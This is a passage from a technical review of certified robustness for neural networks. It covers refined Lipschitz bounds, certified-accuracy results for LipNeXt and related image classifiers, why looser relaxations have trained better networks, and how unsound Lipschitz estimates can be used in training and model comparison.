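Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, keep ordinary ReLU networks and refine the norm product instead. Two neurons in a layer with exactly opposite pre-activations are never active together, so the refined product excludes that combination. For the function x, written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the refined product gives the exact constant, 1, while the plain product and LipSDP both give 2. They prove that deep networks can approximate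 sufficiently smooth functions as closely as desired while this bound stays fixed. In their experiments, penalizing the bound made the networks less sensitive to input changes, with comparable accuracy.

Even the plain product can work as well as tighter bounds during training. Kuang and colleagues trained networks under a limit on the product of norms. At most of the limits they tested, these networks fitted the data better than those with layers based on semidefinite programming. The networks used sines and cosines instead of ReLUs, which avoids some causes of looseness, so the result may not carry over to ReLU networks.

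### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The largest of these models belong to LipNeXt, a family of 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the family with earlier models, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The radii are Euclidean distances.

| Dataset and radius | Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Certified (%) |
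|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet* | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt* | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LipNeXt* | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet* | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

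\* trained with additional AI-generated images

A radius of 36/255 is small. In a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of 36 levels in one of the 3,072 colour values, or about 0.65 levels in each of them. The certified share falls quickly as the radius grows. For the larger LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10, it is 81.7% at 36/255 but 55.8% at 108/255.

Certifying at larger radii also lowers ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for radii 36/255 and 1, and the second is 16 percentage points less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Huang and colleagues, the best certified training lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with ordinary training.

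More parameters help, but not in every setting. On ImageNet at the smaller radius, LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more, although BRONet had the additional images. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt further raised its accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, because the model overfitted. With generated images, the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter version rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy, so each added image helps less as the dataset grows.

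Instead of ReLUs, LipNeXt uses an activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. Its certificates rely on orthogonal weight matrices, but training keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Hu and colleagues use a truncated series for the matrix exponential, correct the accumulated error once per epoch, and train in a 16-bit format. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The corrected test for rounding could turn such results into certificates for the deployed network, but its error terms could be large in a 16-bit format.

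A small L and high accuracy are not enough to establish robustness. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports an MNIST network with 97.1% accuracy and a certified bound of 9.8. If the bound covers the whole vector of scores in the Euclidean norm, a certificate at radius 0.3 requires a margin above √2 · 9.8 · 0.3 = 4.16. The accuracy figure does not show how many images have such a margin.

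### Why looser relaxations have trained better networks

Researchers have repeatedly got worse results from training with tighter output bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured the share of images certified against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Training with intervals gave 86.8%, while the much tighter CROWN and DeepPoly relaxation gave 70.2%.

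With a perfect optimizer, training with a tighter relaxation would do at least as well as training with a looser one. If one relaxation is never looser than another, it certifies every image that the other does on any given network, including the best network that the looser one could produce. Jovanović and colleagues proved this and concluded that tighter relaxations give worse results in practice because gradient-based training finds worse weights with them.

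This can happen even with a single neuron, such as ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable bias between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. DeepPoly's lower line has slope 0 if w is at most 0, which also gives 1. If w is positive, DeepPoly switches to slope 1 and the lower bound becomes w, so at w = 0.1 the bound is only 0.1. Lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient points towards larger w.

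*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by smoothing out such jumps. It averaged the training loss over small random changes to the weights and followed the gradient of the average. The table gives the certified accuracy in percent. CROWN-IBP is a variant of CROWN that needs less computation because it substitutes back only once, from the output.

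| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, tighter relaxations give better results. This is good evidence that optimization causes the paradox, although DeepPoly's best result is only 0.65 points above the best result for intervals.

These experiments concern bounds on outputs, and Lipschitz bounds may behave differently. Huang and colleagues got better networks from a tighter Lipschitz bound, while Kuang and colleagues got good results from the loosest one. A simple bound is therefore worth testing before computing a tighter one in every training step. Any sound method can certify the finished network, whichever bound was used in training.

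### What an estimate is good for

That separation also allows training to use unsound numbers. According to Balauca and colleagues, leading certified-training methods deliberately make their interval bounds unsound during training, because sound ones restrict the network too much. This is legitimate as long as a sound method computes the final certificates. Under the same condition, training can penalize sampled gradients or a rough estimate of a matrix norm.

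A poor estimate can still ruin the training. When Huang and colleagues ran only two steps of power iteration from a random start, the network reached 76.7% accuracy but a certified share of 0.5%. With ten steps, the certified share was 51.6%. Two steps gave 54.3% when they started from the vector saved in the previous round. Training can apparently favor weights for which the estimate is too low, so it helps to compare the estimate with a sound bound from time to time.

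Estimates can also be better than sound bounds for comparing models. Rescaling a network's neurons can change its norm product without changing its behaviour, so a ranking by norm products could place two versions of the same network far apart. Sampled gradients give the same result for both. A ranking by sampled gradients is useful for choosing which models to examine further if each model gets the same search effort and nothing hides the gradients.

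A third use is to find bounds that are needlessly loose. Luo and colleagues searched numerically for the steepest slopes of common activation functions. Earlier work had given the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, as 1, but the correct value is 1/4. In a norm product, using 1 instead of 1/4 multiplies the bound by four for each sigmoid layer. The search supported the smaller value, which was proved using calculus.

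None of these uses justifies a certified radius or the statement that the constant is *at most* the estimate. If the steepest slope found is 3, a report should give 3 as a lower bound on the constant and describe the search. If a search finds a slope of 3 in network A and 5 in network B, A may still have the larger constant. Proving that A's constant is smaller requires a sound upper bound on it below 5.
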